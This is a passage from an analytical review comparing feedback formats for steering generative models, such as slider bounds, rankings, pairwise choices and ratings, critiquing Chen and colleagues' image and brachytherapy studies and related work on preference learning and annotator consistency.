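Chen and colleagues recorded how long each answer took. At the end, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each format "takes a lot of mental effort to use", let them fully express their preferences, and gave results they trusted to be optimal.

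| Format | Seconds per answer (standard deviation) | Mental effort | Expressiveness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 9.7 (4.7) | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 (12.3) | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 (14.0) | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Pairwise choice | 2.8 (1.4) | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 |

Participants found bounds the most demanding, most expressive and most trustworthy format. Bounds differed significantly from each of the other formats in effort and trust, although the trust difference from partial ranking was borderline at 0.05. The paper also calls bounds significantly more expressive than partial ranking, but the adjusted p-value is 0.06.

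The trust result is weaker than it looks, because people can feel sure they found the best picture when they didn't, and the bounds interface gave them more reasons to feel sure, including extra pictures from just outside their limits. The expressiveness result is easier to interpret, since people who have just read a brief about realism and colour will naturally feel that sliders marked "realism" and "colour vividness" let them say what they mean.

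The times and effort ratings for the other three formats don't match. A pairwise choice took a quarter as long as a full ranking, yet participants rated pairwise choice as more effort. They may have been rating the whole task, which takes more rounds with pairwise choice. Chance could also explain the half-point gap, since with 12 participants it amounts to six people each changing their rating by one point.

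Partial ranking took longer than full ranking, even though it asks for fewer picks. Chen and colleagues suggest that deciding which pictures belong in the top three takes extra time. The standard deviations for both formats are about as large as the averages, which usually means that a few answers took very long. A few people who paused or got distracted could therefore account for much of the gap. Typing numbers and commas also takes longer than clicking on pictures would.

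### The stopping measure

Chen and colleagues wanted a measure of confidence that didn't depend on what people said. They reasoned that someone who trusts the system will stop soon after a good picture appears, while someone who doubts it will keep looking. Their measure, iteration stop efficiency, is

1 − (M − M_G)/M

where M is the total number of rounds and M_G is the first round in which a good picture appeared. A picture counts as good if its utility is within a set margin of the best available. The formula simplifies to M_G/M, the round of the first good picture divided by the total number of rounds.

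| First good picture | Person stops after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 1.00 |
| Round 1 | Round 2 | 0.50 |
| Round 2 | Round 10 | 0.20 |
| Round 8 | Round 8 | 1.00 |
| Round 8 | Round 9 | 0.89 |

A system that takes eight rounds to find a good picture can therefore get a perfect score, while one that finds a good picture immediately gets 0.50 if the person looks at one more set before stopping. The score is highest when people stop as soon as they find a good picture, however long that took. It is therefore a poor guide to which format is fastest, and can even be lower for a format because it is fast.

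People also stop or continue for reasons unrelated to confidence. The instructions advised participants to explore options before making a final selection, so anyone who did so lowered their score. The flat fee of $19 per session gave them a reason to finish early. And because the researchers used a formula to define what counts as good, a participant whose judgment of realism differed from GPT-4o-mini's might sensibly have kept searching.

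In the main comparison, bounds scored higher than the other formats on this measure, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues thought people needed more practice with an unfamiliar format, so they ran another experiment in which participants used only bounds, four times in a row. On the fourth trial, the average score was 0.82, significantly higher than the scores for the other three formats in the main study. But those scores came from people's second use of each format, and more practice might have raised them too.

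A separate experiment tested the extra pictures, labelled "adjacent images" in the interface, that C-MoSH finds just outside the limits. The full system scored 0.80, significantly higher than the 0.62 for the version without C-MoSH (p = 0.04). The researchers conclude that the extra pictures are the main source of people's confidence.

That may be right, but a less favorable explanation would also fit the scores. Someone who always stopped after five rounds would score 0.60 if the first good picture appeared in round three, and 0.80 if it appeared in round four. The higher score could therefore mean that the extra pictures delayed the first good one. To rule this out, a reader would need to know both the round in which the first good picture appeared and the round in which the person stopped.

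The result also makes it harder to credit bounds for the main findings, because the main study offered adjacent images only with bounds. If adjacent images do build confidence, they could also do so for someone who is ranking pictures. A system that learns from rankings could show a picture with a little more realism and less colour than the current favourite, and label it that way.

### How the design favoured bounds

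In the bounds condition, the sliders began at positions based on the researchers' guess from the brief, and participants could change several bounds in the first round before the usual limit of one change per round applied. For a scholarly journal, a reasonable guess would rule out most of the brightly coloured pictures before the person had done anything. The instructions describe no such head start for the other formats, although a system that learns from rankings could use the same guess as its initial estimate of what the person wants. The head start probably matters most for the utility ratio, because the researchers measured it at the second round.

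The bounds system also chose its pictures to achieve a high utility ratio, while the other systems chose theirs by expected information gain, which can favour pictures that aren't very good. The difference can be large early on. A system using information gain might show a very realistic picture and a very colourful one to find out which quality the person prefers, when the person wants something in between. In the researchers' simulations, the other formats did better once they used the same selection method as bounds, but bounds still performed best.

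The most serious problem is that the goal, the sliders and the score all used the same two attributes. The researchers asked participants to ignore everything else about the pictures, such as an odd expression or a badly drawn hand. Each picture came with its scores, on the same scale as the sliders, so participants could set sensible bounds by reading the numbers. Participants who ranked or chose pictures could also use the numbers, which may be why full ranking seemed so easy. *GANSlider* (2022), a study of people using sliders to reproduce a target face, hid the remaining distance to the target. Users in an earlier study had sometimes relied on that number alone and stopped paying attention to the sliders.

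This study tests how well each format works when a person already knows which attributes matter and the system can measure them. People who steer an image model for themselves rarely have their goal laid out this way. The argument for choosing and ranking depends on people recognising a picture they couldn't have described, and the study gave participants no such picture to recognise.

The trade-off between realism and colourfulness came partly from the scoring. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini that the two scores usually move in opposite directions and often add up to between 75 and 110, and that it should check whether its scores reflected an appropriate trade-off. A picture that was both realistic and colourful may have received lower scores than it deserved. This doesn't obviously favour one format, but the "best available" picture was identified from scores that these instructions may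 have skewed.

The study also used fairly basic versions of the rival formats. Pairwise choice had no button for "about equal" or "neither", and rankings had no line between acceptable and unacceptable pictures. Of the five questions in the screening quiz, three were about bounds, one was about partial ranking, and none was about full ranking or pairwise choice. Workers needed three correct answers to take part. The emphasis on bounds was reasonable preparation for an unfamiliar format, but it selected for people who understood that format.

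Some features of the design put bounds at a disadvantage. Participants already knew how to rank and choose. The limit of one change per round slowed anyone who wanted to adjust both attributes. The sliders could not set a maximum, so someone looking for a cover with very little colour could lower the minimum vividness but couldn't ask the system to avoid bright pictures. In a ranking, they could have put those pictures last. Participants were told that more vividness was generally desirable, while the scholarly briefs called for restraint, and it's unclear how people reconciled the two.

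Chen and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that the results come from one image task and one group of online workers, that tiredness or time pressure may have affected the stopping measure, and that allowing only one change per round may be too restrictive. They add that people may struggle to express complicated preferences as bounds, and that the computation could become slow with many attributes. They call for studies in other fields and with experts.

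They also say they left out prompting because they were interested in preference learning in general, so they didn't compare against methods specific to generative AI. This is an important gap for a person using an image generator, because someone who wants a muted documentary portrait of Einstein could type those words and might get one in seconds. Experiments by Vafa and colleagues suggest that prompting often fails when the goal is a particular picture, but the goals in the magazine task were broad descriptions, for which prompting should work better.

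### Planning radiation treatment

Chen and colleagues also compared the formats on a harder problem, planning brachytherapy for three past patients with cervical cancer. A specialist tried to match the plan that the hospital had actually used, with a limit of 30 minutes. The six objectives were a high dose to the tumour and low doses to the bladder, rectum, bowel, cervix and nearby mucosa.

The researchers scored each plan by converting each objective to a scale from 0 to 1, dividing it by the figure for the hospital's plan, and averaging the six results. A score of 1 means the plan was about as good overall as the hospital's.

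| Format | Average score over three patients |
|---|---|
| Bounds | 1.11 |
| Full ranking | 0.82 |
| Partial ranking | 0.80 |
| Pairwise choice | 0.80 |

The gap is much larger than any in the image study. For one patient, the hospital's plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder 457.8 centigrays. With bounds, the specialist found a plan that was better on both measures, with 96.0% coverage and 436.2 centigrays. With pairwise choice, the specialist found it difficult to beat a plan with 89.0% coverage and 556.3 centigrays. That plan meets the bladder limit given earlier but not the bladder aim, and it narrowly misses the minimum for tumour coverage.

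Bounds work unusually well for radiation doses. With pairwise choice, the specialist has to weigh two lists of figures against each other, and the choice doesn't show which figure decided it. If the first ten choices all depend on tumour coverage, the system may learn very little about what the specialist wants for the bladder.

But the comparison involved only one specialist, who knew which format they were using. The small variation between patients doesn't measure how much specialists would differ. Practice could also matter, because someone who plans for the same patient several times learns what is achievable. A plan can also score well despite trade-offs that a clinician would reject. For example, a plan that was 20% better than the hospital's on five objectives but only half as good on tumour coverage would score 1.08.

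In this case, an optimisation program, not a generative model, calculated each plan from the patient's scan and the chosen dose limits. The case supports using bounds when an expert thinks in measurable quantities, but it is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be for pictures or text.

Other results suggest that planning with bounds is practical, but they don't compare it with rankings or choices. In one test of the planning tool in *ALMo*, a clinician judged 13 of 20 plans for past cases better than the plans the hospital had used, and the other seven slightly deficient. In a second test on five cases, planning took 17.6 minutes on average, compared with 30 to 90 minutes in earlier reports of conventional planning. The researchers moved the sliders themselves, so this test doesn't show how quickly a busy clinician would learn to use them.

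### Other trials with images

The image-steering system MultiBO provides the clearest additional comparison between formats. Rajagopalan and colleagues had people steer towards a target image over 50 rounds, either by choosing between two images or by picking the best from a larger set. They compared the final image with the target using LPIPS, a score designed to reflect how different two images look to people, so lower scores are better.

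| Images per round | Images shown in 50 rounds | Distance from target (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 300 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.64 |

Picking from four images brought people much closer to the target than choosing between two. On a second measure, the similarity between the image-recognition model CLIP's representations of the result and the target, larger sets scored 0.94 and pairs 0.81. Going from four images to six made almost no difference, and with ten the result was nearly as poor as with pairs. Rajagopalan and colleagues think people choose less reliably when they have too many options. They didn't measure reliability directly, so the selection method may also have worked badly with large sets.

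This is consistent with Saha and Gopalan's result about naming a single winner, because MultiBO, like the picture grids described earlier, can learn about a whole region of settings from one pick. People also see more images, so they are more likely to come across a good one even if the system learns nothing extra.

The comparison holds the number of rounds constant, like the second-round measure in the magazine study, which again puts pairs at a disadvantage. Someone choosing between two images sees half as many as someone choosing from four and probably answers faster. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if they spent the saved time on more rounds. But people using MultiBO also have to wait while it generates the next images, and if that wait is long, getting more from each round matters more than saving a few seconds of thinking. The magazine study didn't have this wait because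 the pictures already existed.

Small differences in this table probably mean little. When a program that could see the target replaced the person and picked images by LPIPS, the final LPIPS distance was 0.59, worse than the 0.55 people reached. Rajagopalan and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice things that metrics miss, but it also suggests that the path a search happens to take can shift the result by a few hundredths. The gap between pairs and sets of four is several times larger, but the evidence for it comes from automatic measures, because the 30 volunteers who judged the final images compared MultiBO with other systems and not with its own pairwise version.

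Rajagopalan and colleagues also ran into the problem of near-identical candidates described earlier, and report that progress can stall once all the images are fairly close to the target. Bounds would help at this stage only if the system could score the remaining difference.

Research on ranking has focused on how to use people's rankings. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) uses a person's rankings to improve images from Stable Diffusion, and analyses how the type of ranking affects the speed of the search. The analysis is useful for designing an interface, but it doesn't cover noisy answers, which the paper leaves for future work, so it doesn't show whether people rank well enough to benefit from longer rankings.

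An older study gives some support for adding sliders to choices. In *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* (2019), participants picked from candidate images and could also explore with sliders. They took significantly less time than with iGAN, an earlier editing tool that also offered candidates, and online judges preferred their results for all four reference images. The researchers noticed that iGAN's candidates tended to become almost identical after a few rounds, leaving people nothing useful to choose between. However, the two tools also differed in other ways, and the sliders moved through possible images instead of setting limits on named attributes.

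None of these image trials tests bounds alongside rankings or choices, so the magazine study has no independent check. There is even less evidence for text, since none of them steers a language model. In the robot-training study described earlier, which didn't involve a generative model, groups also worked better than pairs. Together with MultiBO, this suggests that people can do better with more than two options at a time, at least up to about six images.

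### A trial that would settle the question

A better trial would use written briefs for half the tasks, as in the magazine study. The other half would show a target picture made by the same model, as Vafa and colleagues did, so that people had something to recognise and the researchers knew the model could produce it. The researchers would have to choose the sliders before the targets, so that some targets would differ from the starting picture in ways no slider covered, as often happens in ordinary use.

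All the formats would start from the same picture and the same estimate of what the person wants, and would use the same method to select pictures. Adjacent images would appear with every format or with none, and attribute scores would be hidden. Pairwise choice would have buttons for "about equal" and "neither", rankings would have a line for acceptability, and people would click on pictures instead of typing numbers. Everyone would practise each format for the same time. Prompting would be a fifth method.

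Each attempt would have a fixed time limit, including the wait for new pictures, so that participants could benefit from a quick format's speed. The system would record the best picture seen so far at regular intervals to show how fast each format worked without needing a stopping measure. For the main result, participants would see their final pictures in pairs a day later, without knowing which method had produced them, and say which was closer to what they had wanted. For the target pictures, independent judges could make the same comparison.

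The trial would need far more people than the magazine study had. Suppose people prefer one method's picture to another's 60% of the time. Researchers would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test. Five methods give ten such comparisons, and a standard correction for testing all ten raises the number to about 330.

If bounds did better than the other formats on the briefs but worse on the target pictures, the magazine result would be correct but narrow, and a system should offer sliders only to people who can already describe what they want. If bounds did better on both, even with targets that the sliders didn't fully cover, their advocates would have the general result that the existing study can't provide.

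## How much signal each format gives for the effort

The number of possible answers limits how much information one answer can give. With five pictures on the screen, there are five possible answers when the person names the best, 60 when they rank the best three, and 120 when they rank all five. The base-2 logarithm of each number is the maximum information in one answer, in bits. Dividing these maximums by the average answer times from the magazine study gives maximum rates, assuming that participants ranked five pictures at a time, as in the example in their instructions.

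| Format | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) | Seconds per answer | Ceiling per second (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Best of five | 5 | 2.32 | not measured | – |
| Best three of five | 60 | 5.91 | 16.7 | 0.35 |
| Full ranking of five | 120 | 6.91 | 11.5 | 0.60 |
| Bounds, in steps of 0.01 | 281 | 8.13 | 9.7 | 0.84 |

The figure for bounds depends on how finely the slider divides the scale. Suppose each of two attributes has a slider from 0 to 1, with the hard bound at 0.30 and the soft bound at 0.70. The person may move one of the four handles or none, and the two handles on a slider may meet but not cross. With steps of 0.01, each handle can move to 70 new positions, so there are 281 possible answers. With steps of 0.05, there are 57, and the rate falls to 0.60 bits a second, the same as for full ranking. With steps of 0.001, it rises to 1.18.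 A designer could therefore raise the maximum rate by giving the slider finer steps, even if people placed the handles no more accurately.

### Why a ceiling is not usable signal

An answer reaches its ceiling only if the system assigns every possible answer the same probability and the person never makes a mistake. In the earlier slider example, the system started with a variance of 0.04 for the person's minimum realism, and one noisy setting reduced it to 0.008. That reduction gives ½ × log₂(0.04/0.008), or 1.16 bits, and a finer slider would add almost nothing because the noise would remain. At 9.7 seconds per answer, the rate is 0.12 bits a second. The person's choice of which handle to move might add a little more information.

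Rankings lose signal in the same way. When the system only has to tell the realist from the opposite character, it has just one bit to learn, however many orders the person could give. The average signal from each format under the Plackett-Luce model is as follows.

| Answer | Average signal (bits) | Signal per second (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between B and D | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Best of five | 0.20 | – |
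| Best three of five | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Full ranking of five | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Full ranking has the highest possible signal per second of the three timed formats in this table, but here its usable signal per second is less than half that of a pairwise choice. Later choices add less than the first because there is less left to learn, but a series of three still gives more signal per second than a full ranking. Choosing between B and D, A and E, and B and E gives 0.52 bits in 8.4 seconds, while one full ranking gives 0.50 bits in 11.5 seconds.

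This example suits pairs unusually well because the system has already narrowed the field to two possible tastes and can pick pictures that separate them. If lighting, pose and background were also uncertain, one ranking could give information about all of them at once. Pairs also involve more waiting. If the system needs ten seconds to make each new set of pictures, the three choices take 38.4 seconds including the wait, and the ranking takes 21.5.

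### Charging each format for its effort

Chen and colleagues compared the formats in simulations that gave each one a fixed budget of effort. They randomly drew weights and bounds for each simulated person, which determined one ideal output, and then measured the utility ratio over ten units of feedback. They averaged ten trials on each of four problems:

- Branin-Currin is a standard mathematical test with two objectives.
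- Four Bar Truss is an engineering problem in which the lengths of the bars trade the volume of material against the movement of a joint.
- The brachytherapy problem uses one real patient's case and trades the dose to the tumour against the dose to the bladder.
- DTLZ2 is another standard test, with either three or four objectives (the paper gives both numbers).

A pairwise choice counted as one unit of effort. Moving a bound counted as two, because the person first decides which bound to change and then how far to move it. Ranking k outputs counted as k units. With five outputs on the screen, the budget of ten units therefore allowed ten choices, five adjustments or two rankings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that k log k units would also be reasonable for ranking, since longer lists are harder to sort. Under the effort values used, bounds generally achieved higher utility ratios than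 the other formats.

The researchers then replaced the assumed effort values with ones based on the times from their user study. They counted a pairwise choice as one unit, bounds as three, a full ranking as four and a partial ranking as five. The measured ratios are closer to 3.5 for bounds, 4.1 for full ranking and 6.0 for partial ranking, so rounding favored bounds and partial ranking. If the limit stayed at ten units, it allowed three bounds adjustments or two partial rankings, while the exact ratios would have allowed only two adjustments or one partial ranking. The researchers also didn't count the effort of setting the initial bounds.

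Chen and colleagues report results under the new costs for two of the four problems.

| Format | Truss | Brachytherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
| Bounds with C-MoSH | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Pairwise choice | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.10 |
| Partial ranking | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.17 |
| Full ranking | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.18 |

On the truss problem, pairwise choice did as well as plain bounds, and partial ranking was only 0.01 behind. On the brachytherapy problem, bounds had a large advantage. The shape of the Pareto frontier may be part of the reason, since it bulges outward for the truss and bends inward for brachytherapy, but two problems are too few to tell.

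The reliability of the brachytherapy gap depends on what the margins mean. If they are standard errors, as the paper says, bounds lead pairwise choice by about two standard errors of the difference and the rankings by only about one. But if every utility ratio lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of ten trials that average 0.80 can be at most 0.13, which is smaller than the reported margin. Either some ratios were negative or the margins are standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, every gap is at least about three standard errors, and the lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

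The simulation results for C-MoSH, the component that shows outputs from just outside the limits, are weak evidence about its value. Chen and colleagues represented the confidence C-MoSH might give people by making some of the simulated adjustments 5% larger. They say its effects are hard to simulate and that their user study is a better guide.

### What the simulated people knew

The simulated person who set bounds had a great deal of help. If the ideal output lay outside the bounds, the program found the bound that excluded it by the most and moved that bound towards it. If the ideal lay inside, the program tightened the bound furthest from it. The size of each move depended on the distance between an output on the screen and the hidden ideal, plus a random error with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

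From each adjustment, the system therefore learned which attribute was wrong, in which direction, and roughly by how much. Someone who knew all that could type in the scores of the picture they wanted. The simulated people who chose and ranked also had exact preferences, but their answers gave only an order. The signal from a slider also depends on how accurately it is set. If a real person could place it with a standard deviation of 0.01, instead of the 0.10 in the earlier example, one setting would give 4.3 bits about the minimum realism instead of 1.16.

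The simulated choices were also nearly free of mistakes. The program added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the utility of each output and then picked the higher total. In the example that scored B and C against soft and hard bounds, B scored about 0.08 higher than C. With errors this small, the simulated person would practically never pick C. Under the noisy-choice rule, the same scores would give B only a 52% chance of being picked.

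Low noise doesn't obviously favour bounds, since it also reduces the careless ordering in the middle of a list that critics of full ranking worry about. But it could still have hurt the rival formats if their systems interpreted answers with the noisy-choice rule at this scale, as the bounds system does for its inferred rankings. Those systems would have treated near-certain choices as almost random and learned more slowly than they could have.

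In the run mentioned earlier, where every format used the bounds system's method for choosing what to show, bounds with C-MoSH still did best and varied less between trials. This is evidence that the selection method does not explain the whole lead. However, the run covered only Branin-Currin, and the simulated bound-setter still moved towards the hidden ideal. In a separate test, bounds were much slower to find good outputs with random selection, so a comparison that gives formats different selection methods can easily mislead.

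### Comparing groups

Groupwise comparison falls between a pairwise choice and a ranking. The person says that one group of outputs is better than another, and the system converts this into pairs. One answer that puts a group of four above a group of five could supply up to 20 pairs. Some of those pairs may be wrong, because a person can prefer one group overall but still like some of its outputs less than one in the other group.

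The robot-training system mentioned earlier, as Shi describes it, measures how similar the robot's movements are and arranges them in a circular chart, with similar movements on neighbouring branches. When the person selects a branch, the system shows the group of movements it contains. Lines across the chart mark suggested comparisons with other groups and comparisons the person has already made. The person then watches two groups side by side and picks the better one.

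*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested group comparisons against pairwise choices on six simulated robotics tasks. Group comparisons produced better robots in all six tasks when they included interactive exploration, and in four when the system selected the groups without any exploration. To check whether groups helped only by supplying more preferences, the researchers also limited how many preferences each method could supply. Both kinds of group comparison still gave better results on average in most tasks. The limit made the test stricter than ordinary use, where much of the reason for comparing groups is that they supply many preferences at once.

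*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an overall gain of 69.34% in final reward. That figure is hard to interpret outside these tasks, because a percentage change in reward depends on where the designer set zero. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an account by the Finnish research centre FCAI, reports that in the smaller study with people, the robots performed up to 60% better after the same feedback time, but that the number of participants was limited.

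This test is fairer than one that counts rounds because it holds time constant. The result supports collecting more information each time a person looks at the screen, as advocates of ranking suggest. But the method relies on a computer being able to sort the movements into meaningful groups. In image steering, a person could easily reject a whole group of dark portraits, but grouping would help less once the remaining candidates differed only in expression.

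### Ranking lists instead of pairs

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) simulated a less laborious way to rank 1,000 texts by how biased their wording is. Each text had a hidden score from 1 to 1,000. The simulated judge ordered two texts correctly about 80% of the time when their scores differed by 90, and almost always when the difference was very large. In some runs, the judge also consistently misjudged up to 200 of the texts.

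The researchers compared 24 rounds of pairwise choices with three rounds in which the judge ranked lists of ten.

| Method | Answers | Pairs obtained | Assigned cost | Correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| Ranked lists of ten | 300 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 0.93 |

Ranking lists therefore gave about the same accuracy for an eighth of the effort, assuming that ranking ten texts takes as much effort as five pairwise choices. Haak and Schaer chose that figure mainly to reflect how much text a language model has to read, though they also consider it a reasonable estimate of human effort. It is probably too low for people, because in the magazine study, ranking a set of pictures took about four times as long as choosing between two, and those sets were probably half the size of the lists of ten texts.

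Even without that assumption, lists would take less time overall as long as ranking ten texts took less than 40 times as long as one choice. If ranking each list took as long as ten choices, the total would be equivalent to 3,000 choices, a quarter of the time needed for the pairwise format.

The eightfold reduction in effort probably overstates the advantage over a well-run pairwise system. When Haak and Schaer dropped the highest- and lowest-rated texts as the comparisons went on, the pairwise effort fell to 4,759 and the correlation fell only to 0.89. For the same number of pairs, those inferred from a list were also less useful across their simulations than those the judge answered directly. This fits the earlier point that the pairs in a ranking repeat some information.

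The next experiment used a language model to judge 3,673 sentences from news articles, which experts had labelled as biased or not. The model's scores classified 78.4% of the sentences correctly with ranked lists and 79.6% with pairwise choices, which cost about eight times as much. These results are a good reason for developers to try lists when scoring a large collection. They are weaker evidence for personal steering, because a model did the ranking, not people, and the aim was to order everything rather than find one favourite.

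### When a mixture does better

A system can also switch formats as it learns, and two papers from 2026 work out when this helps. Both combine pairwise comparisons with ratings, where the person judges one output on its own, most simply with a thumbs up or down.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) puts ratings and comparisons into one model by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the border between good and bad. The movable line a person could add to a ranking works the same way. The paper then simulates 100 items and divides a fixed budget between the two kinds of answer.

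When both kinds of answer cost the same, the system chose pairs at random and every item mattered equally, mixing them brought no benefit. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split gave similar accuracy, with comparisons slightly ahead. The researchers then changed the conditions:

- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- The system collected the ratings first and used them to direct most of the comparisons towards items that already looked good.
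- A few items were far better than the rest, and the accuracy measure gave much more weight to getting the best items right.

Under these conditions, mixing the two kinds of answer did better than using either alone at every budget tested. The largest gain came when the system was also given the group each item belonged to, out of five. With the biggest budget, the accuracy score rose from about 0.6 with one kind of answer to over 0.9 with both. The split made little difference as long as each kind received at least a tenth of the budget.

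Ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones but are poor at separating the good ones from each other, because each item is judged only against the same line between good and bad. Comparisons are better at telling good items apart, but they waste effort if the system doesn't yet know which items are worth comparing. Fageot and colleagues add that viewing the items is often what takes the most effort. Once someone has watched a long video, rating it takes little extra effort, and so does comparing it with another they have already seen.

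These tests used far more feedback than one person would normally give to steer a model. Splitting the largest budget evenly would allow 50,000 ratings and 6,250 comparisons for just 100 items. Mixing ratings and comparisons also worked best with much smaller budgets when answers could show how strong a preference was, but an even split of the smallest budget would still require 250 ratings and 83 comparisons.

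Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, have a goal closer to steering: finding the best few items on a small budget, with no need to score the rest. Their system can ask for a thumbs up or down on one item or a comparison of two, and the two kinds of answer can differ in cost and accuracy. It chooses each question by calculating which one would most reduce the expected loss from selecting the wrong items, per unit of cost. Like Fageot and colleagues, they describe ratings as more useful early and comparisons as more useful once the leading items emerge. In their simulations, the method outperformed the few existing alternatives.

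While designing this rule, Goldberger and Rudi found a problem that also affects any count of bits per second. A rating gives information about how good the items are on average, which a comparison cannot. A system that counts every reduction in uncertainty as signal will therefore favour ratings, even though raising the value of every item equally would not change which are best. They designed their measure to ignore information about the average. A steering system might want to keep some of it, because a screen of poor items is a good reason to look elsewhere.

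They also warn against judging a question only by whether its answer could immediately change the selection. When the leading items are well ahead, no single thumbs up or down can do that, so every question would be worthless by that measure. But several answers together could still change the selection, and one answer can help the system decide what to ask next.

The same reasoning suggests when to combine bounds with choices. In the magazine study, moving a bound took as long as about three and a half pairwise choices, which could give at most about 3.5 bits. If all the pictures in the starting pool are equally likely to be the best, a bound must exclude about 91% of them to give as much information. If each choice gives only 0.31 bits, as the one between B and D did, excluding about half the pool is enough.

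If pictures are spread evenly over realism, a first hard minimum of 0.50 excludes half of them and gives one bit in 9.7 seconds. Raising the minimum to 0.55 excludes only a tenth of the remaining pictures, which gives 0.15 bits for the same effort. At that point the person would do better to choose between pictures. Setting bounds first and choosing afterwards should therefore beat either format alone when the first bound excludes much of the pool. If it would exclude very little, the person may as well start with choices.

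## Whether people answer consistently and whether the format changes the answer

The signal calculations so far assume that a person has fixed utilities and that every format measures the same ones. Three kinds of consistency are relevant to this assumption: whether a person repeats their answer, whether they agree with other people, and whether they give compatible answers in different formats.

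Suppose the realist and the opposite character both follow the noisy-choice rule exactly, and a researcher checks their answers about pictures B and D.

| Check | How often the answers match |
|---|---|
| The realist chooses between B and D twice | 70% |
| The realist and the opposite character each choose once | 30% |
| The realist chooses once, then ranks all five pictures | 70% |

The realist picks B over D 82% of the time, so two of the realist's choices match in about 70% of cases. A choice and a ranking also match in about 70% of cases, because the realist would put B above D in 82% of rankings. The two characters rarely match because they have different tastes, so their match rate doesn't show how carefully either of them answers. A format therefore changes the answer only if answers match less often across formats than within one. The match rate within one format can be low when the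 preference is weak. The realist only slightly prefers B to C, and two choices between those pictures would match just 53% of the time.

Bounds need a different check because they don't refer to particular pictures. If the realist sets a minimum realism of 0.50 and later picks D, which scores 0.40, over B, the choice conflicts with the bound.

### Asking the same person again

Researchers seldom measure test-retest reliability, which is whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found only 56 papers reporting it among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Annotation teams usually check whether different annotators agree, which can't separate differences in taste from random mistakes.

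One recent exception, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), resembles personal steering because participants judged answers to their own questions. They compared two chatbot responses to a query they had once typed into ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68% of cases. If every pair were equally clear and nobody switched to "about the same", this would mean that people picked the response they preferred 80% of the time, about as reliably as the realist picks B over D.

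People who first called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The noisy-choice rule predicts a gap in this direction, but with so few answers the gap could be due to chance. The researchers used only the "much better" answers to test their model. A steering system couldn't do the same, because most preferences in later rounds are slight.

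People may answer more consistently when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were, then later rescored some pairs with the responses in reverse order. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

Asking people to confirm an earlier answer is a poor substitute for asking the question again. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a test of choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected. Fifty people compared AI-written texts, with four swaps each, and 39 did not object to any of the swaps. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, and people probably care less about unfamiliar text than about a picture they want. Even so, people may say yes when a system shows them an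 option they rejected and asks, "You chose this one, is that right?"

Repeating questions also takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that it can make people careless. Checking for circular answers, such as B over C, C over A and A over B, avoids the repetition but is a weak test when preferences are mild. The realist would give circular answers about these three pictures 21% of the time, compared with 25% for someone choosing at random. A single ranking can't be circular, so it looks consistent even if the person ordered the pictures arbitrarily.

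### Ratings against choices

Most of the evidence on whether formats give compatible answers compares choices with ratings, in which people score one output at a time. An early study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen online workers scored each response on its own, from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the pairs and chose the better response or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three.

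The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 and a 4 counted as a preference for the first response. The two formats gave the same verdict in only 40.6% of pairs, which means that they conflicted in 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people because it swaps the figures for people and for GPT-3.5.)

Most of these conflicts were mild. In about 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two formats gave opposite winners. Ties are common with ratings because the scale has only seven steps and people rated about 80% of the responses above 4. When both formats gave a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time. The pairs on which they agreed had larger rating gaps, as you'd expect if people make mistakes mostly when two responses are close in quality.

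The study also can't separate the effect of the format from disagreement between people, since different workers used each format. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by checking how often a fourth worker's choice matched the combined choice of three others. Counting half a match when only one side said "equal", they found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, ratings and choices matched 63% of the time, so they conflicted about as often as answers from people using the same format. The format may still have had some effect, because a verdict combined from three workers should be steadier than one worker's choice.

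In a follow-up, people saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. The choices implied by these scores conflicted with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 comparisons, even though the scale was the same and only the display had changed. The researchers think that people notice different qualities when they see two responses together. But they don't report collecting the separate ratings a second time, so we can't tell how much of the 58% would have appeared without the change in display.

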